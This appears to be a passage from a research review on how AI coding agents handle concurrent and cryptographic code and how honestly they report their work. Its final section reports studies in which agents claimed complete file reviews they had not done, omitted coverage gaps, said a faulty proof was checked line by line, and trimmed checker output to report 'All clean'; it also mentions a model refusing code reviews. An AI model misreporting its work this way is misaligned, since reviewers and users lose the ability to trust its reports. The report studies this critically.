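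Some of the deadlocks may be fairly mild. In the sample report that Huang and colleagues print, the two blocked threads are idle workers in a thread pool, waiting for tasks that never come. The program probably never shut the pool down, so it would hang instead of exiting. That is a bug, but a less alarming one than two threads stuck halfway through an update, each holding a lock the other needs.

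The ranking is also less certain than it looks. When Java Pathfinder crashed or ran out of resources, the researchers counted the program as wrong, because the tool had finished on their own solutions. They acknowledge that such cases may be inconclusive. If all of those programs were correct, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 would tie at 93 out of 115.

Some programs also failed to run concurrently. Across all models, 23 used only one thread. In 19 of these, the model had designed the code for several threads, but the code never started any.

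The three-attempt column overstates how well the models would do in practice. It counts a problem as solved if any of three programs passes, but a developer with three programs that all seem to work would need a model checker to know which one to keep.

### What a pass leaves open

Java Pathfinder searches only up to a depth limit and a time limit. To set the depth limit, the researchers ran it on their own solution to each problem and allowed ten times the depth it reached for the models' programs. The time limit is nine seconds in the configuration they print. Together with the caps on threads and iterations, these limits keep the search manageable, but Java Pathfinder can miss errors that lie beyond them.

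Huang and colleagues argue that small numbers are enough, since adding threads to a shared counter creates more orderings but no new kind of mistake. This is reasonable for a counter but less convincing for code that behaves differently once a buffer fills or a table has to grow, as Bun's table of file names did only after 270,272 entries.

The checker also has no specification of what each program was supposed to do. To find out how much this matters, the researchers read a random sample of 115 of the 829 programs that had passed and confirmed 106 as correct, a precision of 92%. Of the other nine, four passed wrong values between threads, two ended threads improperly, two had threads that never interacted, and one had incomplete classes. In one example, the task called for threads that coordinate through a shared object, but the model gave each thread its own object, so the program passed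 because its threads shared nothing and could not race.

The 92% applies only to programs the checker accepted, so it does not show how many of the rejected ones were fine. Applying it to GPT-5's score would lower that score from 77% to about 71%, but the sample covered all 23 models, and the figure for GPT-5 alone could differ.

Many coding benchmarks instead score a program by its similarity to a reference solution. Huang and colleagues tried this with the parts of CodeBLEU that compare syntax and data flow, but the scores were a poor guide to correctness. Zephyr 7B scored 0.53 and solved 3.5% of the problems, while WizardCoder 33B scored 0.46 and solved 41.7%. Correct programs scored slightly higher on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. This is to be expected with concurrent code, because moving one line outside a lock can break a program while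 hardly changing its text. A reviewer who approves code because it resembles a familiar pattern may miss such errors.

The newest models in the study are GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from 2025. Huang and colleagues planned to add newer ones to a public leaderboard, but the paper's figures are for models now at least a year old.

### Agents that can compile and run their code

More recently, *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (Bantel, Roth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, giving them a coding agent's usual tools and up to two hours per program. The agents wrote seven numerical routines in C++, such as matrix multiplication, once as ordinary serial code and once in each of four frameworks for parallel programming. In these frameworks, the programmer divides the work into tasks and states which depend on which, and the framework decides when each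 runs.

Errors specific to concurrency were rare. Across the 175 programs, the researchers traced two failures to missing or incorrect dependencies between tasks and one to a deadlock. Most other failures came from code that did not build or from ordinary mistakes in algorithms and indexing. Of the 108 programs that the agent had built at least once, 90 gave correct results, compared with 5 of the 67 that it never built. The three better models produced correct and truly parallel code in 57% to 82% of cases.

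One of the dependency errors, made by the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, would be easy to miss in review. The model wrote a matrix routine that divides the matrix into tiles and declares which tile each task needs. All the declarations were present and contained sensible names, but they named the local variables that held pointers to the tiles, not the tiles themselves. The framework therefore tracked the addresses of temporary variables, which the program kept reusing, and the tasks ran in no reliable order.

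This low count of concurrency errors is weaker evidence than it appears, because Bantel and colleagues judged programs by their output. They ran each program at most fourteen times, twice at each of seven thread counts, and do not report using a race detector or model checker. The buggy stack in *Mizzle* would very probably have passed these tests. An agent can also pass an output check by avoiding concurrency. Seven supposedly parallel programs by the model Qwen3.6-35B gave the right answer but contained no parallelism, which the researchers found only by looking beyond the output.

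*ConCovUp* (2026) found that general coding agents are weak at writing tests that provoke the bad orderings unless they have special tools, and names Claude Code and OpenCode as examples of agents that lack them. Ordinary code search does not show an agent which variables several threads share, or which chain of calls leads to each access. The paper's system uses static analysis to supply both.

### Models as race detectors

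If tests cannot show whether a model's concurrent code is correct, a team might ask another model to review it. *DRPBench*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests part of this skill by asking 15 models to predict data races without running any code. The benchmark uses 1,003 programs from SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools. People annotated 549 races in these programs by variable and line, so correctly guessing that a program contains a race is not enough.

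The best model, Gemini 3 with extra reasoning, had an F1 score of 74.89%. F1 combines precision, the share of reported races that are real, with recall, the share of real races that the model reports. If precision and recall were equal, Gemini 3 would have found about 411 of the 549 races, missed about 138 and raised about as many false alarms. Most models scored below 60%, and Llama 3 70B scored 8.80%.

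In the paper, models commonly failed because they lost track of a shared variable that appeared in many places, or because they misread synchronization that did not use standard constructs. The second weakness is serious in a reviewer, because people who write low-level code often build their own locks and flags, which is where they most need a second opinion.

Conventional tools have weaknesses too. A study presented at the Internetware conference in July 2026 compared them with language models on more than 3,950 files (about 1.4 million lines) from standard benchmarks, Linux kernel verification tasks and large real projects. The models had 4 to 235 billion parameters and were tested with direct prompts, with prompts to reason step by step, and in an agent workflow with several stages. The agent workflow achieved the best F1 score, ahead of tools such as ThreadSanitizer, with significantly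 higher precision and comparable recall. It did not need to compile or run the code.

For a team choosing a reviewer, this means the agent's alarms deserve more attention than a conventional tool's, but the absence of an alarm is about equally informative from either. The study also found that the models and the conventional tools raised false alarms on different code patterns, which is a good reason to use both.

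Moine and colleagues tackle false alarms more directly by requiring the model to support each bug report with a machine-checked proof that some ordering produces the bug. An agent proved planted bugs for less than a dollar each on average. It also found two previously unknown bugs in Saturn, an OCaml library of concurrent data structures. But such proofs don't reveal the bugs that a model overlooks, and this method cannot prove bugs that depend on weak memory ordering.

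Models overlook more errors as programs grow. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), which tests for data races among other errors, most models' ability to detect violations collapsed on programs of 101 to 400 lines. They were still good at recognizing correct programs, but a model that approved nearly everything would be too.

The strongest models seem to do better when they can see all the relevant code. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) cites a finding by Jain and Purandare that frontier models reliably detect data races and deadlocks in small programs, leaving aside weak memory ordering. The paper's own agent had to diagnose failures in a repository of about 406,000 lines, which was too large for it to read in full. The order of events that had caused a failure was recorded only in the state of the running system. The agent's wrong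 guesses were consistent with what it had seen, so a better reasoner might have made the same guesses from the same evidence.

### Evidence from real repositories

Very little of the evidence concerns code that people use. *Our new report* (2025), from CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests. It found concurrency and dependency problems about twice as often in the 320 that AI had helped write as in the 150 it classed as human. That category covers faulty dependencies as well as misused locks. CodeRabbit also had to infer who wrote what from signs of AI involvement, so AI may have helped write some of the code it classed as human. And the company benefits if readers conclude that AI-written code needs more review. These problems are plausibly more common in AI-assisted code, but the factor of two is not a reliable estimate.

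*ConcurBugBench* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, may be a better test, but it was still unfinished in July 2026. It collects nearly 200 real concurrency bugs from Go, Rust, C and C++ programs for agents to find, trigger and repair. Building it is difficult partly because concurrency bugs have no common symptom, such as a crash, that would let one tool recognize them all, so the team has to build a separate check for each bug. The benchmark will measure how well agents deal with existing bugs, not how often they introduce new ones.

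Any future error rate for agents would also need to be compared with the human rate, which is unlikely to be zero. *Breaking the Coupling* (2026) reports 187 data races in eight common modules of Linux 6.17, 59 of which the researchers identified as harmful. These races were present even though kernel developers have had race detectors for years and many are experts in this kind of code.

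## What goes wrong when agents write cryptographic code?

In published tests, language models often misuse cryptographic libraries, and telling them to write secure code helps only slightly. But the models in those tests date from 2025 or earlier, and none could compile and test its own code as an agent would. The tests also cover only part of what can go wrong. Cryptographic code is secure only if it uses its algorithms correctly, its running time and memory accesses reveal nothing about the secrets, and attackers can't quickly solve the mathematical problem behind the algorithm. Checkers can catch some misuse and prove that some code has no timing leaks, but they can't establish that a mathematical problem is hard.

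### What a repeated nonce costs

AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305 are two standard schemes for encrypting data so that nobody without the key can read it, or change it unnoticed. Both take a secret key, a message and a 12-byte nonce. From the key and the nonce they generate a stream of random-looking bytes, K, and combine it with the message P using XOR (⊕), which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. If a program encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, K is the same both times, and anybody who sees the two encrypted messages can combine them:

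C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If code encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, XORing the ciphertexts cancels the keystream, so an eavesdropper who can guess one message can work out the other. With GCM, the attacker can also recover the key that authenticates messages and then forge new ones, as Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) explain in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*.

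Rust's type system can check that a nonce has 12 bytes, but not that it is unique, because uniqueness depends on which nonces have already been used with the key. The Rust library ring prevents some reuse by making its encryption function take ownership of the nonce, so the compiler rejects a second use of the same variable. But the code still compiles if two variables hold the same bytes, or if a server restored from a backup starts counting from an old number.

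Programs often pick each nonce at random instead of keeping count. After 2³² messages under one key (about four billion), the chance that any two nonces match is about 1 in 2³³. This is safe enough if the random number generator works and the program changes its key in time, but a type can't express either condition.

### 240 encryption programs in Rust

Elsayed and colleagues had three models write short Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt a message with one of these two schemes. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and the older GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder. The models only had to call an existing library correctly, not implement a cipher themselves. Each model answered four prompts ten times for each scheme, for a total of 240 programs.

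| Prompt | What it added to the basic request | Programs that compiled, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 21 |
| Constraint-based | The code must be secure, handle errors and compile | 14 |
| Chain-of-thought | First answer three questions, including how to generate nonces securely | 4 |
| Security-focused | A list of mistakes to avoid and functions to call instead | 17 |

Only 56 programs (23.3%) compiled. The researchers attribute 41.3% of the failures to calls to functions that don't exist. Some of those calls may have been nearly right. The paper's example is generate_nonce(), but a function with that name appears in the researchers' own prompt and in a program that compiled.

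The paper goes too far in concluding that asking a model to reason first is unsuitable for cryptographic code. An agent would have seen the compiler's error messages and could have fixed many of these mistakes. The researchers also set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time, so ten answers to one prompt are far from ten independent trials. The study is closer in size to 24 experiments than to 240.

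The researchers found security flaws in 32 of the 56 programs that compiled (57.1%), but in 30 of these the only flaw was that the program crashes if a cryptographic operation fails. An attacker who can send corrupted messages could use this flaw to shut down a server, but not to read anything. Many Rust programmers would also let a short demonstration program crash this way.

Two programs (3.6%) had critical flaws, and Gemini wrote both. One hard-coded its secret key as "an example very very secret key." The other was a response to the chain-of-thought prompt, which had just asked for the scheme's most critical security requirement. It generated a nonce properly and encrypted a message, but later reused the nonce to encrypt the same message while demonstrating another feature of the library. Because the message was the same both times, this program reveals none of it, but a developer who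 reused the pattern for two different messages would expose them.

CodeQL, a general-purpose static analyzer, missed both critical flaws. It raised two false alerts about a program that creates an array of zeros and then fills it with random bytes. CodeQL incorrectly flagged the zeros as a fixed nonce.

The researchers' own analyzer, which looks for nine patterns of cryptographic misuse, caught both flaws and raised no false alarms. On 20 test cases adapted from a Java benchmark, it found 14 of 18 flaws. The comparison favors their tool because they designed it for the mistakes they expected in this kind of program. They also checked everything it flagged by hand, but that can't reveal the flaws it missed. The tool only approximates the nonce rule, by flagging any loop that encrypts without drawing fresh random bytes. It would therefore flag a program that correctly uses the message numbers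 1, 2, 3 as nonces, and it cannot detect a nonce that repeats after a restart.

### Changing only the security instruction

In *CIPHER*, Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how much asking for secure code helps prevent such mistakes. They wrote 150 Python tasks, each in three versions that differ only in their security advice. The insecure version includes plausible bad advice, such as turning off certificate checks for compatibility. The neutral version asks for production-ready code, and the secure version spells out good practice and forbids known mistakes. Seven models answered every prompt five times, and GPT-4o then searched the 15,750 answers for 58 types of flaw.

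| Model | Flawed answers, secure prompt | Neutral prompt | Insecure prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 71.7% | 74.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 51.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.0% | 68.8% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.7% | 73.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.2% | 90.2% | 88.9% |

Across all the models, the security instruction lowered the share of flawed answers by 2.5 percentage points compared with the neutral prompt, though GPT-5.1 Codex did best with the bad advice. Manolov and colleagues found that the secure prompts often prevented the mistake they named but left other flaws. Such an instruction therefore helps mainly with mistakes its author has already thought of.

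The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the rates. The 58 types include some that no attacker could exploit directly, such as hard-coding one signature algorithm. GPT-4o judged the code without seeing the task, so it could not tell whether another part of the program was supposed to handle a missing step. The researchers audited 210 of its verdicts and found about 86% accurate. Oddly, a small open model did best and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst. Perhaps larger models write longer programs, leaving more code in which the judge could find flaws, but the paper does not test this.

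The newest models in *CIPHER*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in autumn 2025, so neither study shows how often current models make these mistakes. Human programmers often misuse cryptography too. Elsayed and colleagues cite an analysis of 11,748 Android apps that found 88% misused at least one cryptographic function, though a whole app has more room for error than a short program.

### How a compiler undoes constant-time code

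A program can use every cryptographic function correctly and still leak its secrets through timing. If it takes one path when a bit of the key is 1 and a slower path when the bit is 0, an attacker who times it often enough can learn the bit, sometimes even over a network. Cryptographers therefore avoid branches that depend on secrets. To choose between two values a and b, they write something like this:

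```
mask = -(cond);
result = (mask & a) | (~mask & b);
```

If cond is 1, the mask is −1, which the computer stores as all ones, so the second line keeps a and erases b. If cond is 0, that line keeps b and erases a. The processor should run the same instructions either way.

The compiler can undo this. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support*, a 2025 proposal from a security company to the developers of LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang and Rust, traces how it happens on ordinary desktop processors:

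1. An early optimization recognizes the two lines as a choice between a and b, and replaces them with LLVM's "select" operation.
2. LLVM turns the select into a conditional move, a processor instruction that takes the same time whichever value it picks.
3. A later optimization replaces the conditional move with a jump. The program now branches on the secret, which is what the programmer had tried to avoid.

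The compiler's behavior is valid under the rules of C, which specify what a program computes but not how long it takes.

Trail of Bits' main example is a function meant to look up an entry in a table without revealing which one. It goes through the entries in turn and uses a mask to discard all but one. With modest optimization, Clang 20.1 compiles this into code with a branch that reads an entry from memory only if it is the secret one. As printed, the function also stops after eight of the table's sixteen entries. An ordinary test could catch that error, because the function returns wrong values, but it could not catch the branch.

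This happens in real libraries. Trail of Bits' 2025 conference talk *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* cites an ETH Zürich study that ran 44,604 experiments with different versions of LLVM and GCC and found leaks that the compilers had introduced. The study included HACL* and Fiat-Crypto, whose developers had formally verified their source code.

Trail of Bits proposes a function named __builtin_ct_select, which LLVM would always compile to constant-time instructions. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) reported in December that the changes were under review for a future release. The review was still going on in May 2026, and Arsenault (2026) asked for another test in *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*. LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1.0 do not list the function among the new built-in functions,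 although the list is not comprehensive. For now, many cryptographers write the sensitive steps in assembly language, separately for each type of processor.

Some commenters wanted the proposal to go further. One reviewer argued that LLVM needs a new type for secret values that permits only safe operations. The maintainer of PuTTY, a remote-login program with its own cryptographic code, pointed out that programmers also write leaky operations by accident, and wanted the compiler to reject them. Trail of Bits replied that this was beyond the proposal's scope and that programmers would remain responsible for how they use secrets. Another commenter thought cryptographers would be thrilled to have 99% of these problems solved, since they currently have to deal with all of them themselves.

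For agent-written code, the reviewers who want a secret type have the stronger case. The new function protects only constant-time code that somebody wrote deliberately, so it doesn't help if an agent compares two secret values with an ordinary ==, which may stop at the first difference. A secret type would make that mistake a compiler error, which agents are good at responding to.

### What a constant-time checker can prove

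In *CT-LLVM*, Zhang and Barthe cite a survey in which only 15 of 27 cryptographic libraries used any checker for timing leaks, and 11 of those 15 used the same one, ctgrind. Because ctgrind observes a running program, it reports leaks only in code that the run reaches.

Zhang and Barthe's own tool analyzes code without running it, as an add-on to an ordinary LLVM build. It treats every input to a function as secret and follows each one through the function. It reports any branch, memory address or instruction with varying running time that an input affects. If it finds none, it has proved the function constant-time, assuming that LLVM's analysis of the code is correct. It also reports every select instruction that depends on a secret, because the compiler might later turn it into a jump.

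The researchers ran the tool on nine widely used libraries. On average, it could fully analyze 36% of a library's functions and proved 61% of those constant-time, or about 22% of all functions. The rest do not necessarily leak. Many inputs are public, and a loop that runs once per byte of a message reveals only the message's length. In an implementation of the encryption scheme Kyber, the tool proved 30 of 41 functions constant-time. Of the other 11, five discard unsuitable random numbers and try again, which is safe, and four contain a select that the compiler handled safely when the researchers checked. One reveals only the length of its input, and one was a false alarm.

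How much of a library the tool can check depends heavily on how programmers wrote it. The tool could analyze 70% of the functions in BearSSL but only 17% in s2n-tls, which relies on other libraries for its cryptography. More than 90% of the functions it could not analyze either choose which function to call at runtime or call one defined in another file. The tool also cannot analyze assembly language, so programmers who use assembly to keep the compiler from adding a leak make their code harder to check.

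Kyber code also had a timing flaw, KyberSlash, which researchers found while formally verifying an implementation. Part of the scheme divides a secret number by a fixed one. On many processors, division takes longer for some numbers than others, so the running time depends on the secret. The division looks harmless in the code because it contains no branch or table lookup. The same code might leak with one compiler but not another, because compilers often replace division by a fixed number with multiplication.

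Most other checks would have missed it. Tests would have passed because the program's output was correct. ctgrind relies on Valgrind, whose standard release does not detect leaks through division, and __builtin_ct_select covers only branches. A proof that code is constant-time, however, must account for every operation on a secret, including ones nobody suspects. CT-LLVM also flagged the division, and Zhang and Barthe found another like it in the Kyber code of the library GmSSL, even though the flaw was already public.

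Neither Elsayed et al. nor Manolov et al. measured timing leaks in compiled code, so their results don't show how often models introduce such leaks. An agent that calls an established library gets that library's protections. The danger is greater when the agent writes a cipher itself or translates one into another language, because it then has to preserve a property that the original source code may not mention.

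### When the mathematics fails

Even a perfect implementation of a cryptographic scheme is insecure if attackers can solve the mathematical problem the scheme relies on. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Nobody had deployed it, but the US standards body NIST was considering it for a standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected computation needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about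 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The weakness was in HAWK's specification, so a fully verified, constant-time implementation would have been just as vulnerable. Designers can also prove that a scheme is secure if some mathematical problem is hard. A proof checker can verify that proof, but not that the problem is hard. Confidence that it is hard comes largely from years of failed attempts to solve it, and AI models can now make many more attempts.

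Confirming an attack is much easier than ruling one out. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack and see whether it worked. The same model also improved an attack on a weakened form of the cipher AES, but that attack takes far too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

A cryptographic scheme can also be insecure even when the mathematical problem it relies on remains hard. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used agents to generate and test attacks on published schemes, and they report that eight of the schemes fail at parameters or claims their designers stated. One is a commitment scheme, which should bind a sender to a single message but lets the sender later open the commitment to any message. In all eight, the flaw was in what the designers had built on top of the hard problem. An agent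 asked to implement a scheme from a recent paper could therefore follow the paper exactly and still produce insecure code.

Established standards are safer, though they depend on the same kind of assumption. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM, the standard that grew out of Kyber, and ML-DSA, a related standard for signatures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, finds the attack far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The group still expects the attack to improve and recommends building systems so that developers can quickly replace one scheme with another. This is a good reason to count a hard-coded signature algorithm as a flaw, as Manolov and colleagues do, even if no attacker can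 exploit it today.

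## Do agents tell reviewers what they have not verified?

Agents often do not tell reviewers what they have not verified. In a benchmark published in September 2026, agents left at least one file untouched in two thirds of their file reviews. In four out of five of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have covered everything or did not mention the gap. This is only indirect evidence about code that agents write, because these agents were reviewing files. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have measured how often agents flag unsafe, concurrent or cryptographic code that they could not verify.

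Suppose an agent writes a Rust wrapper for a C library, then writes a work report, which is its own account of what it changed, ran and established. In the report, the agent could say that it left some work undone, such as reading the C function's source. It could say that some of its work is unverified, perhaps because the tests passed but none of them moved the object to another thread. It could also state a condition the code relies on, such as the C library keeping a certain buffer alive until the session ends.

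Most of the research concerns work left undone, which is the easiest to check because researchers can see whether a transcript contains a file's text. There is least evidence about the condition, which is probably what a reviewer needs most when no checker can verify the code.

### Reviews of files that nobody opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five sets of files to review. Three contained code: a billing service, a cloud infrastructure configuration, and a payments service that was nearly ready for release. The other two were a collection of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Each set had between 100 and 519 files, with one to four planted defects. The researchers prompted the agent to write a one-page brief and to report how it had scoped its review.

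The tasks were long but feasible. The researchers did not break tools, withhold files, or use prompts that pressured the agent to lie. Even the largest set fit within every proprietary model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the billing service took up only 3.5% of the smallest window.

To find out which files an agent had read, the researchers searched its transcript for lines that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as touched if any tool's output included at least one such line. This rule is very lenient, because an agent that searches a whole repository for one word gets credit for every file from which the search returns a unique line. Files read by subagents, the helpers that an agent can start, also count.

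Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged what each agent had told the user. In 409 of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 213 it did not mention the gap. The researchers call both groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading. In the other 152, the agent admitted it had not covered everything.

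| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
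| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has fewer runs because it refused the three code reviews. The models misled users in different ways. Grok-4.6 seldom claimed a complete review, but it usually didn't mention the gap in its coverage. Claude Opus 5 always described its coverage, but the description was wrong more than half the time. Grok's omission is arguably the lesser problem, since a careful reader can notice that a report doesn't mention its scope and ask about it.

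Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The misses came from unread code rather than from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many admissions came in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew the review was incomplete.

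In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the text. Under a stricter rule, many more reviews would therefore have counted as incomplete.

### Dividing the work among subagents

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents. With subagents, the agents touched 97.3% of the files on average, up from 86.9% without them, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%.

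With subagents, reports on incomplete reviews were misleading more often, at 93.8% compared with 80.7%, and the researchers conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. But far fewer reviews remained incomplete, 195 instead of 342. Misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, so users were better off overall with subagents.

One likely difficulty is that the main agent has to rely on what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them.

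### Limits and possible causes

The benchmark's rates apply to demanding reviews. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so the researchers made them larger and spread the evidence for each defect across connected files. They mostly used Claude Opus to try out the designs, which may have biased the results against it. The judge was also a Claude model. It judged every incomplete run eight times and reached the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. This shows that the judge is consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

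Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to have finished. A grader who sees only the final report may prefer a report that claims full coverage to one that admits a gap, and claiming to have read 500 files takes much less work than reading them. They did not test this explanation, but OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Perhaps the training taught them to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they stopped early on one they could have finished.

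### Reading without checking

An agent can also open the right file and fail to check it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change. It also wrote that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that didn't have one.

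The researchers tentatively suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the one in the file. Agents seem likely to make the same mistake with unsafe code, because many unsafe blocks follow well-known patterns that are correct only if a particular condition holds. An agent that knows the pattern might recall the condition and report that the code meets it without checking.

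### Errors in real work reports

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming work with the agents' own records of what they had done. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers had agreed to make public. The researchers called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. They did not call a claim unfaithful just because a test was missing.

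The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. The true share for this sample may be higher, because they could not settle some claims from the records and did not count those as unfaithful.

Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of claims go wrong. In each case, a user had challenged the agent, which then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

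| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | After testing a plugin's startup with a mock client, the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung on the next attempt. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent cut a code checker's output down to a line showing that the checker had run, and reported "All clean." |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio function for a program's silence, though none of its observations isolated that function. |
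| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had been merged over an hour before the agent wrote the fix. |

Some claims fall into more than one category. The shares describe mistakes that a user noticed, so they may differ in reports that nobody questions.

In many of these cases the agent had done real work and its tests had passed, but it drew too broad a conclusion. In one, a database needed the same indexes on newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent said that all tasks were complete. But the tests did not show what happened to a table that already had a composite key. For such a table, the code returned before it reached the step that ensured the indexes existed.

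The same gap can exist between "Miri reported no errors", which covers only the tests that ran, and "the unsafe code is sound", which covers every possible caller.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should include the test, the conditions it ran under and what remains to be checked. For the plugin, that would mean giving the result with the mock client and adding that startup in the real program was untested. This sounds sensible, but they have not tested whether it would change what reviewers do.

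After users challenged a false claim, they needed an average of 4.3 more conversation turns to deal with the problem. The agent's recorded response and execution time averaged about 13 minutes, with a median of under six.

### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records of the session. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.42% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the simple request, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

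These are good results, but the researchers measured them against their own annotations, and they warn that the annotations and the detector may share errors. FaithDetector raised some false alarms because it required too much evidence. In one session, the agent said that installing a package had generated a certain file, as that command normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

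FaithDetector checks only what a report contains, which is a more serious limitation for unverifiable code. If an agent never mentions whether its code is safe to use from several threads, FaithDetector has no claim to check. About a third of the misleading reports in Smyth and colleagues' benchmark misled by omission in this way. Yang and colleagues note that rewarding agents during training only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. They propose also penalizing reports that hedge so much that they understate the work the agent did.

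### What developers complain about

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied many more sessions, 20,574 from September 2024 to April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done, and kept 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and confirmed 93%.

Agents had misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes, a share of complaints rather than of sessions. Typically the agent said that a feature, test or upload had succeeded, and the developer soon found that it had not. In over a quarter of these cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction and said it had met the developer's condition despite visible evidence that it hadn't.

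Among episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% and corrected itself unprompted in only 2.99%.

This method cannot find false reports that nobody noticed. A developer can check a claim that a button works by clicking on it, but a claim that a function is free of data races might go unchallenged for years. The complaints are therefore likely to underrepresent false claims about the kinds of code discussed here.

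Yang and colleagues give fairly weak evidence that false reports are a growing problem. They cite a rise over the period in the share of complaints that were about false reports. But there were fewer complaints per user message overall, so a larger share need not mean more false reports. The rise is also not statistically significant within code editors alone or within command-line tools alone. False reports make up more of the complaints about command-line agents (26.66%, compared with 20.36% in editors), and command-line sessions were concentrated late in the period, which could explain much of the rise.

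The two studies overlap because Yang and colleagues drew their 339 claims from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labeled. SWE-chat supplied more than a quarter of the 20,574 sessions. The SWE-chat sessions date from January to April 2026, and Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses that had labels. The results therefore provide little evidence about other companies' models or any model released since the spring.

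Neither study shows that agents intend to deceive anyone. In nearly half of the false reports, Tang and colleagues could not tell from the log what had gone wrong.

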